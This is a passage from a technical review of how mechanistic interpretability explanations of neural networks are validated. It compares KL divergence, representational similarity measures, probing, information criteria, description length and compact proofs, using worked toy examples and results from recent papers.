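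The loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. Suppose the original network gives that token a probability of 0.5 and two others 0.4 and 0.1. If the reconstruction swaps the last two probabilities, the loss does not change, but the KL divergence is 0.6 bits. Some reconstructions score above 1 because the network predicts the text better with them than with its own states. *C²R* (2026) counts any score of 1 or more as full recovery, but a score above 1 means that the reconstruction has changed the network's behaviour. The KL divergence is therefore the better measure for judging an explanation.

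Neither score shows that the features are the right ones. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. Loss recovered was only modestly lower with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and very close with 50 million. The features were much less consistent. In one set-up, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those learned from 500 million, as did 29% of those learned from 50 million. Two autoencoders can therefore preserve a network's outputs about equally well but explain them with largely different features.

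In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial internal states from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance in these states. One recovered 43% of the true features, but the other three recovered only 7–9%. The experiment measured how well the designs reconstructed internal states rather than outputs, but it shows that explanations with equal scores can differ greatly in correctness.

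Swapping in a reconstruction is an intervention on the network, but it tests all the features at once. It can show that together they carry the information the network needs, but testing whether each one has the role the explanation gives it requires changing features separately. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning* takes a step towards this by measuring how much the KL divergence rises after ablating (removing) part of the sparse representation.

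### Comparing distributions after interventions

The same divergences can form part of a causal test. In the consistency condition, let L(do(μ)) and H(do(ν)) now stand for distributions of results instead of single values. For a divergence D, the average error over the sampled interventions is

E[D(τ(L(do(μ))), H(do(τ(μ))))]

In the example with X and Y, the KL divergence between the observed distributions is zero. But if the investigator sets Y to values drawn from a standard normal distribution and compares the distributions of X, the reversed model's average error is 1.8 bits.

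*Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Complex Simulation Models* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of error to train surrogates, which are simpler and faster stand-ins for a simulation. The simulation was of an epidemic on a grid, in which people catch a disease from their neighbours, recover, and later become susceptible again. The surrogates predicted only how many people were in each state. One was a set of standard epidemic equations, another was a recurrent neural network (a network that processes sequences), and the third combined the two.

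The researchers trained one version of each surrogate only on runs without lockdowns and another on a mixture of runs with and without them. A lockdown temporarily reduced the infection rate to zero. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood of 1,000 new runs, in thousands. For a given set of test runs, this equals the KL divergence plus a constant, so lower is better.

| Surrogate | Test without lockdowns: trained without | Test without lockdowns: trained on mixture | Test on mixture: trained without | Test on mixture: trained on mixture |
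|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 1.64 | 2.22 | 21.8 | 2.09 |
| Equations and recurrent network | 1.43 | 1.86 | 8.40 | 1.99 |
| Equations only | 2.15 | 7.63 | 10.0 | 4.01 |

In all three cases, the version that better matched runs without lockdowns did worse on the mixture. Anyone who chose a surrogate by how well it matched those runs would have picked the wrong one for studying lockdowns. In the simulation, any lockdown led to fewer infections than no lockdown. But when the researchers trained the recurrent network five times on runs without lockdowns, none of the five trained networks ranked no lockdown as the worst option, and one ranked it as the best.

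Dyer and colleagues call the two kinds of training "observational" and "interventional", but in an earlier version of the paper, *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators* (2023), they acknowledge that these names are inaccurate. Even in the runs without lockdowns, they set the infection rate and the initial number of cases from outside, which counts as intervening. The "observational" training failed because it left out the interventions that mattered for the policy question.

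KL divergence is never negative, so a low average limits how many errors can be large. If the average is 0.1 bits, at most 10% of the sampled interventions can have an error of 1 bit or more, though those might still be the ones that matter most.

An explanation can match the system's distribution of outputs after every intervention and still be wrong about what would have happened in an individual case. Suppose the input x is 1 or −1, a hidden random variable u is 1 or −1 with equal probability, the system outputs x times u, and the explanation outputs u. Whatever value the investigator gives x, both output 1 half the time. But in a run where x and u are both 1, changing x to −1 would change the system's output to −1 and leave the explanation's at 1. If the system is a computer simulation, the investigator can check this by rerunning it with a different x and the same random numbers.

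## Checking whether the explanation resembles the system's internal representations

An explanation can predict every output and still describe the wrong internal process, so investigators also compare its variables with the system's internal states. They can't match the values directly, because a network layer may have thousands of activations where the explanation has one variable, and they don't know in advance which activations should correspond to it. Most measures therefore compare how similar the inputs are to one another in the explanation with how similar they are in the network. If the explanation represents two inputs as nearly alike and a third as very different, the network's states should be nearly alike for the first two and very different for the third.

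### Four measures of similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare models with brain recordings. It has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs and run both the system and the explanation on them.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate the distance between the system's two internal states.
3. Do the same for the explanation's variables.
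4. Correlate the two lists of distances.

With N inputs, each list contains N(N − 1)/2 distances. The investigator chooses the type of distance and the type of correlation.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares covariances instead of distances. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, gives a formula for the linear version:

CKA = ‖C_XY‖² / (‖C_X‖ ‖C_Y‖)

Here C_X and C_Y are the covariance matrices of the system's states and the explanation's variables, C_XY contains the covariances between the states and the variables, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA lies between 0 and 1. If the system's state and the explanation each have a single variable, CKA is the square of their correlation.

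Procrustes distance treats the states as two clouds of points. The investigator centres both clouds, scales them to the same size, and rotates or reflects one until it fits the other as closely as possible. The remaining distance is the minimum of ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q, where each row of X and Y holds the values for one input. If the clouds have different numbers of dimensions, the investigator must first add zeros to the one with fewer or project the one with more onto fewer dimensions.

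Probing tests whether a simple decoder, the probe, can read the explanation's variable from the system's state. The investigator records the state for many inputs and labels each state with the value the explanation assigns to the variable for that input. The investigator then trains the probe, usually a linear regression or a linear classifier, on some of these examples and tests how well it predicts the labels of the rest.

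Rotating the system's states, shifting them all by the same amount, or changing their overall scale doesn't affect any of the four measures, provided that RSA uses straight-line distance. The first three give a different score if one direction of the state space is stretched more than the others, or if the state includes unrelated activity. A linear probe can compensate for both by adjusting its weights, given enough data. More flexible probes can also undo nonlinear transformations.

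### A perfect score for a wrong explanation

In the three-variable system, the chain is wrong about what m does, but its m equals the system's m on every input. RSA and CKA therefore both give 1, the Procrustes distance is 0, and a probe decodes m perfectly. None of these scores depends on whether m affects y.

These measures can't even distinguish the variables. Since x, m and y are all linear functions of one another, comparing the chain's m with the system's x or y gives the same perfect scores. More generally, Méloux and colleagues point out that these measures capture what information is present but not how the system causally transforms it.

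Sweeney points out that two language model tasks can use the same prompts, and so produce identical internal states, but require different words as answers. Training on one task may change the output layer in a direction unrelated to the change the other task requires. In one experiment of this kind, Sweeney tried to predict which of several training sets would transfer best to a new task. Predictions from the internal states alone were right 20% of the time, no better than chance, while a measure that also used the errors in the model's outputs was right 66.7% of the time.

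### A poor score for a correct explanation

Suppose a system has a state s that takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and outputs 1 if s is odd and 0 if s is even. The explanation has a variable p for the parity of s and says that the output equals p. The abstraction map translates 0 and 2 into p = 0, and 1 and 3 into p = 1. Whatever value an investigator gives s, the explanation predicts the right output, so it is exactly valid. But RSA compares these distances:

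| Pair of states | 0 and 1 | 0 and 2 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in s | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Distance in parity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two rows have a correlation of −0.32. States 0 and 2 are fairly far apart in s, but the system treats them identically.

A wrong explanation can do much better. Suppose someone claims that the output depends on whether s is at least 2.

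| Explanation | RSA | Linear CKA | Procrustes distance | Accuracy of best linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of s (correct) | −0.32 | 0.20 | 1.05 | 75% |
| Whether s is at least 2 (wrong) | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 100% |

The wrong explanation scores better on all four measures because size is easier to see than parity in how the system stores s. Comparing outputs at s = 1 and s = 2 would have exposed the mistake.

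The investigator could apply the abstraction map first and compare p with the parity of s instead of s itself. The correct explanation would then score perfectly. However, this only checks that the values match on ordinary inputs, and the chain's m also passes that check.

The probe's failure on parity is also misleading, since a linear classifier can't separate 0 and 2 from 1 and 3 on a line. A slightly more flexible probe would be right every time. But if two inputs put the mapped part of the system in exactly the same state and the explanation gives its variable different values for them, no probe can be right on both, no abstraction map can work, and the explanation is invalid. Decodability is therefore necessary for validity, although a failed probe may only mean that the probe was too simple or had too little data. A low RSA score is even weaker evidence against an explanation.

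Unrelated activity can also lower the scores of a correct explanation. Suppose the three-variable system's internal state contains m and another unit that affects nothing, varies independently of m and has three times m's standard deviation. The CKA between this state and the correct explanation's m is only 0.11, though a linear probe still recovers m perfectly. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, note that adding enough irrelevant activity can bring both RSA and CKA arbitrarily close to zero, even if part of the network still carries out the original solution.

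### The same function with different representations

Simple networks can vary in this way without any irrelevant units. Suppose a network adds two inputs, each of which is 0 or 1. It could copy them into two hidden units and add those units' values. It could also multiply the second input by 10 on the way into its hidden unit and by 0.1 on the way out. Both versions output the same sums, but the RSA correlation between their hidden layers is only 0.50.

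Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out how much the internal representations of linear networks with one hidden layer can differ when the networks fit the training data equally well. Such a network computes y = W₂W₁x, where W₁x is its internal representation. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the representation but not the output. Their analysis covers every setting of the weights that minimises the training error, however the network arrived at it.

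Most of these solutions allow almost any representation. In one example, researchers arranged the hidden states of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy. If the network also minimises the total size of its weights, or the combined size of its hidden activity and output weights, the training data completely determine the similarities between hidden states, and the representation can vary only by rotation and reflection.

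In simulations, Braun and colleagues gradually changed the weights of networks while keeping their training error at the minimum. RSA scores involving the unconstrained solutions fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. Scores between constrained solutions stayed constant, but two such networks that computed the same function still did not match perfectly if they minimised different quantities. A linear decoder that worked at the start soon failed as the representation drifted.

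The reverse also happens. A change to W₂ alone gives the network a new function and leaves its hidden states exactly as they were.

The researchers also changed the internal representation of a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits, without changing its answers on the whole training set. They adjusted the weights until the hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. Before the adjustment, the network had learned a representation from small initial weights that reflected the digit classes. Ordinary training may therefore not produce anything like the elephant picture, even though such a representation is possible.

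Braun and colleagues also found that, in linear networks, robustness to random errors in the weights is enough to push them towards the constrained solutions, because it favours small hidden activity and small output weights. Good performance on new data and robustness to input noise are not enough. A similarity score is therefore better evidence about function when there is reason to think that both networks have constrained solutions.

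### Different organisation with the same scores

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, altered the internal organisation of networks to see whether the usual measures would change. They trained small image classifiers to recognise handwritten digits, from 20 random starting points per condition. In one condition, an extra training objective pushed neurons tuned to the same digit to respond more alike. Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of the images correctly.

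To describe the difference, the researchers treated each neuron as a point positioned by its responses to the inputs, and called the resulting cloud the encoding manifold. RSA instead treats each input as a point positioned by all the neurons' responses to it. The researchers compared encoding manifolds using Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances within one cloud can be matched to those within another.

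| Similarity to the ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Networks with clustered neurons |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes R² | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Only the last measure changed significantly, but the others are not completely insensitive to clustering. In a separate series of runs with the additional objective made five times stronger, RSA fell to 0.90 and CKA to 0.94, while Gromov–Wasserstein similarity fell to 0.28.

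The clustered networks also relied on more specialised groups of neurons for each digit, judging by estimates of how much each neuron contributed to the answers. They were slightly worse at recognising heavily blurred images, averaging 28.2% accuracy compared with 31.8%, but this result is weak because the difference was not significant at any single level of blur.

It is less clear whether the two kinds of network use different algorithms. A high-level explanation might group neurons in a way that makes it valid for both. Bertram and colleagues do not claim that encoding manifolds identify causal circuits, and they have not yet tested Gromov–Wasserstein distance on systems with known circuit differences. The additional objective also changed the connections between neurons and how selective each neuron was, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of clustering.

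In their recordings from mouse retina and visual cortex, a well-chosen 5% of the neurons brought most of the scores close to their maximum, and RSA and CKA stayed high even when the 5% was chosen at random. An explanation that accounts for a small part of a system could therefore score as well as one that accounts for all of it.

### The choice of inputs

The score also depends on which inputs the investigator compares. In the parity example, leaving out s = 2 changes the RSA correlation from −0.32 to 0, and leaving out s = 3 instead changes it to −1, although the explanation is equally valid in each case.

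*A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) measured this effect in a setting with an independent standard. Vowels differ in the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which standard software can measure from a recording. The paper used RSA to compare these measurements with 27 representations of speech in 15 languages. The median score was 0.90 for trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for simple spectral features, and 0.50 for networks with random weights.

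The choice between RSA, CKA and Procrustes made little difference to the overall ranking. The three measures' rankings of all 27 representations had correlations between 0.94 and 0.97. Excluding the untrained networks and other controls, which were easy to tell apart from the rest, lowered the correlations to between 0.78 and 0.91.

The choice of vowels mattered more. English had 28 vowel categories in the study, and the researchers drew 500 random selections at each of six sizes. They were trying to measure the advantage of trained models over spectral features, which was 0.0545 in the English data. Estimates of this advantage from two random selections of five vowels differed by 0.146 on average. The number of vowels had no measurable effect on the average estimate. Limiting the selections to ones about as spread out as the vowels of real languages removed only about a fifth of the variation.

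Merging the 28 categories into 12 also raised the scores of the six weakest representations by 0.12 on average, but those of the six strongest by only 0.03. In Polish, discarding vowels shorter than a set minimum changed the gap between trained models and spectral features from −0.047 to −0.002.

Rankings were more stable than the size of the gaps. The rankings of the 27 representations from two random selections of 14 vowels correlated at 0.93 on average, but with selections of five vowels the average correlation was only 0.54. The paper argues that the choice of what to compare matters more than the choice of measure. These results support that argument for the size of a difference, but for rankings they support it only with small sets of categories. The vowel-selection results come from English alone, so the figures may not apply to other data. An investigator can still list the inputs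 and categories used and repeat the comparison with other reasonable choices.

### When hard tasks force networks to align

If only a few internal arrangements can solve a task, representational similarity should be better evidence. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) argue that hard tasks meet this condition, and they prove two main results about networks with common types of nonlinear unit.

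Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map plus a constant shift converts one layer's states into the other's. They are strongly aligned if their individual units match, apart from order and scale. Yamins and Nayebi prove that if two networks are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers, the units that the task uses must match individually at the earlier layer. The share of matching units is at least m/d, where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the fewest units that any network of that design can use to solve the task. For example, if a layer has 100 units and the task requires at least 80 of them, at least 80% must match.

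The second result assumes weak alignment only at the final layer. If both networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer contains redundant units, alignment spreads backwards one layer at a time. The researchers call this zippering. It can fail for some combinations of weights, but these have zero probability if the weights are drawn from a continuous distribution. A version for approximate alignment also requires that small differences at one layer do not correspond to very large differences at the layer before.

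These results would explain why networks that perform well on difficult visual tasks often resemble one another and the visual cortex. Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that it is still unknown whether the assumptions hold in practice. Nobody has established how close trained networks or brains are to minimal. Training also does not choose weights at random, so it might favour the exceptional combinations.

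RSA and CKA scores can be low even if the assumptions hold, because two networks may have the same distinct units but different numbers of copies of each, which changes the distances between states. Yamins and Nayebi propose removing duplicate units before comparing the networks. In transformers, the design behind most language models, their results on individual units apply to the attention and feedforward components but not to the residual stream, the running total to which those components add their outputs. Comparing units in the residual stream could therefore miss a real match.

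Qian and Pehlevan's experiments show that networks can solve an easier task in very different ways. They trained 40 recurrent networks to add up whichever of two noisy signals a cue indicated. All 40 kept the running total in much the same way, by moving along a line of nearly stable states. They then trained another network with a penalty for resembling the first solution, and it solved the task using oscillating activity instead. This does not contradict the theorems, which require minimal networks and a sufficiently hard task. But the task allowed other solutions, so the agreement among the 40 networks came from the way they were trained.

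The theory also has limited relevance to validating a high-level explanation, because it compares two complete networks that solve the same task, while an explanation usually merges many states into one, as the parity explanation does. It doesn't support the chain explanation of the three-variable system either. The theorem applies only to used units, and m is not one because it has no effect on y. To find out whether a unit is used, an investigator has to examine its outgoing connections or intervene on it.

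### Detecting a shared interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, use similarity for a narrower purpose. They try to determine whether two networks carry out the same high-level algorithm without first working out what that algorithm is. Because networks with the same algorithm can have different representations, they compare groups of networks rather than single ones. Their method, called Congruity, works as follows:

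1. Make variants of network A by altering components that play no part in the task, and do the same for network B.
2. Take two variants of A and one of B. Check whether the first variant of A is closer to the second than to the variant of B, judging by how well a linear map converts the states of one into those of the other.
3. Repeat the comparison with the roles of A and B reversed.
4. Do this many times and add up the shares of "yes" answers from steps 2 and 3. If the sum is t, the score is 1 − |t − 1|.

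If the two groups are indistinguishable, each share is about one half, so t is about 1 and the score is close to 1. If variants are always closer to their own group, t is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 within the sorting group but 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the scores also reflected that some algorithms were more alike than others.

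They then compared language models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Earlier research had found that models in the same family used the same circuit for this task, but the two families used different circuits. The average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the researchers could not say exactly why.

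Congruity depends on how the variants are made as well as on similarity. To make them, the investigator has to know which components can change without affecting the algorithm. Sun and Toneva identify these components by intervening on the network. If they overlook a component that matters, some variants may carry out a different algorithm. The variants also need to be representative of the many ways a network could carry out the algorithm.

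The mathematical guarantees also require that the two networks give similar outputs, and that linear maps can approximately recover the outputs from each layer's representation and the representation from the outputs. Small changes in a circuit must cause only small changes in its representation, and the representation must preserve the differences between circuits that the investigator cares about. The guarantees are weaker for very general interpretations, because networks that fit the same general description can differ greatly inside.

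A high score means that an explanation already validated for one network probably also applies to the other, which could save a lot of work if one network is much smaller. A high score provides no evidence for an explanation that nobody has validated on either network. Two copies of the three-variable system would get a perfect score, and the chain would still be the wrong explanation for both.

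## Checking whether the explanation is short for what it accounts for

A table of 1,000 recorded inputs and their outputs fits the record perfectly, but it doesn't explain the outputs or predict anything about the next input. Compression measures rule out such tables by weighing an explanation's fit against its length.

### Penalties for extra parameters

The two best-known scores of this kind are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

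AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, n is the number of observations, and L is the probability of the data under the fitted explanation. Lower scores are better. AIC is designed to favor explanations that accurately predict new data from the same source, and it adds 2 points for each parameter. BIC approximates a Bayesian comparison of the candidates, and it adds ln n points for each parameter, or about 6.9 points with 1,000 observations.

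### A hidden backup path

One of Méloux and colleagues' test cases shows how such a penalty can select the wrong model. The system computes y = m OR (a XOR b). In all natural data, a and b are both 0, so a XOR b is always 0 and y always equals m. The proposed explanation is y = m.

Suppose an investigator fits two tables to 1,000 observations. One gives the probability that y is 1 for each value of m, using 2 parameters. The other gives it for each combination of m, a and b, using 8. Both fit perfectly, so ln L is 0 for both. Each parameter adds 6.9 to the BIC, which is 13.8 for the small table and 55.3 for the large one. Taken at face value, the gap between the two scores means odds of a billion to one in favour of leaving out a and b. But if m and b are 0 and the investigator sets a to 1, the system outputs 1, while the explanation that leaves out a and b predicts 0.

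The billion-to-one odds are an artifact of BIC's formula. Its penalty assumes that the data bear on every parameter, but six of the eight parameters describe combinations that never occurred. An exact Bayesian calculation, with the same independent prior for every entry in both tables, applies no penalty for those six and favors neither table. More data of the same kind makes BIC more misleading, since the BIC difference doubles to 83 with a million observations.

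Méloux and colleagues pair this system with a twin in which a and b have no connection to y, and for which the explanation y = m is valid. Since the two systems produce identical records, any score that depends only on the record and the length of the explanation is the same for both. Telling them apart requires a faithfulness test, which disturbs a and b.

### Counting bits

Minimum description length (MDL) counts bits instead of parameters. In its two-part form, the score is the number of bits needed to state the explanation plus the number needed to correct its errors on the data.

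Suppose a language has eight symbols (m, a, b, 1, NOT, AND, OR and XOR), each taking 3 bits. The explanation y = m needs one symbol, or 3 bits. The system's own rule needs five symbols, or 15 bits. Neither needs any corrections, so the wrong explanation, y = m, is 12 bits shorter.

The rule y = m can remain the shorter explanation even after a counterexample. If a were 1 in one of the 1,000 observations and y = m got that output wrong, identifying the exception would take about 10 bits. The total would be 13 bits, still less than the alternative's 15. A second exception would reverse the ranking. Ignoring a single exception makes sense if the data are noisy, but in a deterministic network one repeatable exception proves that the rule is wrong.

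The result also depends on the language. If the symbol for AND stood for the whole rule m OR (a XOR b) instead, both explanations would take 3 bits. By a standard theorem, though, switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator. If one explanation makes more errors than another, the extra bits needed to correct them eventually exceed that amount as data accumulate. If both fit perfectly, the choice of language can decide the ranking however much data there is.

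### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck applies the same trade-off to a single variable. It scores a summary T of an input X by

I(X;T) − β I(Y;T)

where I(X;T) is the number of bits of information that T gives about X, and I(Y;T) is the number it gives about the output Y. The first term is the cost of what T retains, the second is the credit for what T predicts, and β sets their relative weight. Lower is better.

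In the parity example from the previous section, a state takes the values 0 to 3 and the output depends only on whether it is odd. If the four values are equally common, a summary that keeps the whole state retains 2 bits and gives 1 bit about the output, while one that keeps only the parity retains 1 bit and gives the same 1 bit about the output. With β = 2, parity scores −1 and the whole state scores 0, so parity, the correct explanation, scores better under the bottleneck, although the similarity measures ranked it below a wrong one. But if β is less than 1, the best summary is a constant, which retains nothing and predicts nothing.

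The bottleneck cannot distinguish variables that affect the output from variables that only predict it. In the three-variable system, m gives all 2 bits of information about y, although changing m does not affect y. *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen, 2024) therefore replaces I(Y;T) with the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from setting T, which is zero for m.

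They tried their version on three simulated systems. In the first, the output depended on the parity of the input, and the method found the correct summary in every run. In the second, the output depended on the sum of two inputs, and another variable influenced both the output and one of the inputs. The method succeeded in 98% of runs.

The third system modelled how four mutations affect body mass in mice. Two mutations together had a much larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, a third partly protected against that combination, and the fourth did nothing. Mouse strain was a confounder, a variable that influences both input and output. It affected both body mass and how common the last two mutations were, so the fourth mutation helped to predict mass despite having no effect on it. In 95% of runs, the method correctly sorted the 16 possible combinations into four groups with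 different effects. The ordinary bottleneck failed on both systems that had a confounder.

The causal version used only observational data. It succeeded because Simoes and colleagues supplied causal information, namely which variable to adjust for, and not because it compressed better. No adjustment would help with the backup path, because the data contain no cases in which a is 1. If an investigator intervened to make all eight combinations of m, a and b equally common, knowing only m would leave an average of half a bit of uncertainty about y.

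Both bottleneck scores also penalise correct explanations. Méloux and colleagues rescale them to run from 0 (no error) to 1 (maximal error). On that scale, the ordinary bottleneck gives the parity explanation an error of 1/(2 + β), or 0.33 if β is 1, because it penalises the one bit that any correct explanation must retain. In their benchmark, both scores assigned high errors to valid explanations.

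### Complexity shift

Complexity shift compares how the system and the explanation respond to a small disturbance. The ideal measure would use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, but no algorithm can compute this in general. Méloux and colleagues use the file compressor zlib instead:

1. Run the system on an input and record the compressed size of its output.
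2. Add a little random noise to the input and repeat.
3. Divide the change in size by the compressed size of the input, and average over many inputs.
4. Do the same for the explanation and take the difference between the two averages.

Despite its name, this score doesn't depend on the explanation's length. It can also miss obvious errors. The rule y = NOT m is wrong on every natural input, but it would get a perfect score because the single character 0 compresses to a file of the same size as the character 1. Méloux and colleagues warn that the results depend on how the software formats numbers and how many outputs there are, so they compare scores only within one system.

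Their benchmark also includes Mallows' Cp, a relative of AIC for linear models. Their version's penalty depends on the number of outputs compared, so a longer internal mechanism does not increase it. Their implementation notes have no entry for AIC, BIC or description length. The case against those three therefore rests on arguments such as the one about the backup path, rather than on benchmark results.

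### Is simplicity evidence of truth?

Penalising length protects against overfitting, in which a flexible explanation fits accidents of the sample. It can also break ties between valid explanations. In the three-variable system, the rules y = 3x + 2 and y = 3x + 2 + 0 × m make the same predictions under every intervention, so there is no reason to keep the longer one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, go further and list simplicity among the "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They use these virtues only to choose among valid explanations, but they use "valid" in a different sense, for any explanation that concerns the network itself, refers to real parts of it, describes a causal chain and makes testable predictions. Both y = m and the system's own rule have this form, so choosing between them depends on the virtues.

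One of the virtues is being hard to vary, which means that no small edit would improve the logarithm of the explanation's accuracy minus its complexity. On the natural data, y = m passes, because every edit either worsens the fit or adds length. The system's own rule fails, because deleting the part about a and b shortens it without worsening the fit. Another virtue, fruitfulness, could reverse this verdict. It means success on new data, which for Ayonrinde and Jaburi includes data that people seek out to refute the explanation. Setting a to 1 would provide such data, but then the intervention would settle the question.

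Whether simplicity is evidence of truth depends on how the system came about. If most systems of a given kind have short mechanisms, y = m is likely to be correct even before anyone tests it. A prior that halves the probability for each extra bit would favour it by 2¹², or about 4,000 to one. But training selects a network for its performance and need not produce the shortest mechanism. Méloux and colleagues cite research on language models that compensate when someone removes a component, as a system with a backup path would.

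It is also unclear which kind of simplicity should count. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish the number of entities in an explanation, its length in bits and its Kolmogorov complexity, and these can rank explanations differently. They illustrate simplicity by comparing the Ptolemaic system, which has many epicycles, with the Copernican system, in which they say planets follow ellipses around the sun. But Kepler introduced the ellipses. Copernicus used circles and kept epicycles, so counting parts would not have clearly favoured his system.

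Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept a complete record of a network's computation as a valid explanation but not as a good one, because it compresses nothing. But compression isn't enough for understanding. In their companion paper on the philosophy of explanation, they point out that a zip file is shorter than the original and not obviously easier to understand.

### Scoring sparse autoencoders by description length

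Researchers usually prefer sparse autoencoders that use few features at a time. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, argue for minimising description length instead. They imagine sending a network's internal states to someone in two parts: a list of the active features for each state, and the dictionary that turns the lists back into approximate states. The dictionary's length is fixed, so with enough data the lists make up almost all of the message. If the dictionary has D features, L₀ of them are active, and each active feature's strength takes B bits, the list for one state takes at most about

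L₀(B + log₂ D)

bits. For an autoencoder trained on GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits for each strength, this comes to 1,405 bits per token. Sending all 768 activations directly would take 5,376.

At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, with only one active at a time. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The autoencoder still has the shortest message, although the comparison favors it because it captures only 93% of the variance in the states, while the other two methods lose nothing.

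These figures also exclude the dictionary's size. At 8 bits per number, the autoencoder's dictionary takes about 154 million bits, so using it saves bits overall only after roughly 39,000 tokens. A dictionary of every possible text would be far too large to send.

Minimising description length and maximising sparsity can favour different features. Suppose properties A and B are each present half the time, independently of each other. An autoencoder could use two features, one for each property, or three, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature option is sparser, with 0.75 active features on average instead of 1, but it takes 2.43 bits instead of 2 if each feature is encoded separately. Minimising description length therefore avoids the unnecessary third feature. If A and B always occur together, however, a single feature for "both" gives the shortest description, even if the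 network uses A and B for different purposes. The coloured digits, whose hue always matched their size, would pose the same problem.

Ayonrinde and colleagues also trained autoencoders directly on images of handwritten digits and compared those with equal reconstruction error. The autoencoder that gave the shortest description learned features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser autoencoders learned features resembling whole digits, and denser ones learned small fragments. Strokes are a sensible way to describe digits, but the experiment included no separate network whose mechanism the strokes could match. The researchers also do not guarantee that autoencoder features are the true factors behind the data.

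*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used description length to compare ordinary autoencoders with ones that group features into blocks, so that one concept can have several dimensions. Three block designs all gave shorter descriptions of the internal states of DINOv3, a vision model, and most of the recovered concepts had two to four dimensions. On artificial data with known factors, the block designs reconstructed each factor with an R² of 0.93 to 0.97, versus about 0.53 for an ordinary autoencoder.

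Here the designs that compressed real states better also recovered known factors better. But the test favoured the block designs, because Fel and colleagues generated the artificial data from the same kind of multidimensional factors that those designs assume. A short description of internal states also doesn't show which features the network uses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard finding features that affect the network's later behaviour as an open problem.

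### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures the length of a proof instead of the length of an explanation. The proof guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network, and its length is roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it. Understanding how the network works should make some of those operations unnecessary.

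The researchers trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' attention to a number grew by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in its value, and the networks then copied the number with the most attention. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof, which relied on this account to different degrees.

| Proof | Knowledge of the network | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
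|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | None | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Its separate pathways | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Best of the shorter proofs | The full account above | 2 million | 70.2% |

A proof has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much harm as it could on any permitted input, so a less accurate explanation should give a weaker guarantee. The results supported this. Some of the shorter proofs simplified the attention pattern to its single largest component, and their guarantees were stronger for networks where that simplification was more accurate, even when the proofs were equally long.

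Trying every input gives the strongest guarantee but requires no understanding. Even a short proof with a strong guarantee would leave out the backup path, because a and b are 0 on every permitted input and have no effect there. The guarantee would still be true, but it would not cover what happens when someone sets a to 1.

A weak guarantee is also hard to interpret, because even a nearly correct explanation can produce one. When Gross and colleagues simplified several parts of the network separately, they had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

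Later in 2024, Wu and colleagues applied compact proofs to networks trained on group operations, a generalisation of arithmetic. Two earlier analyses of such networks had given contradictory explanations that both seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote in 2025 that nobody yet knew how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

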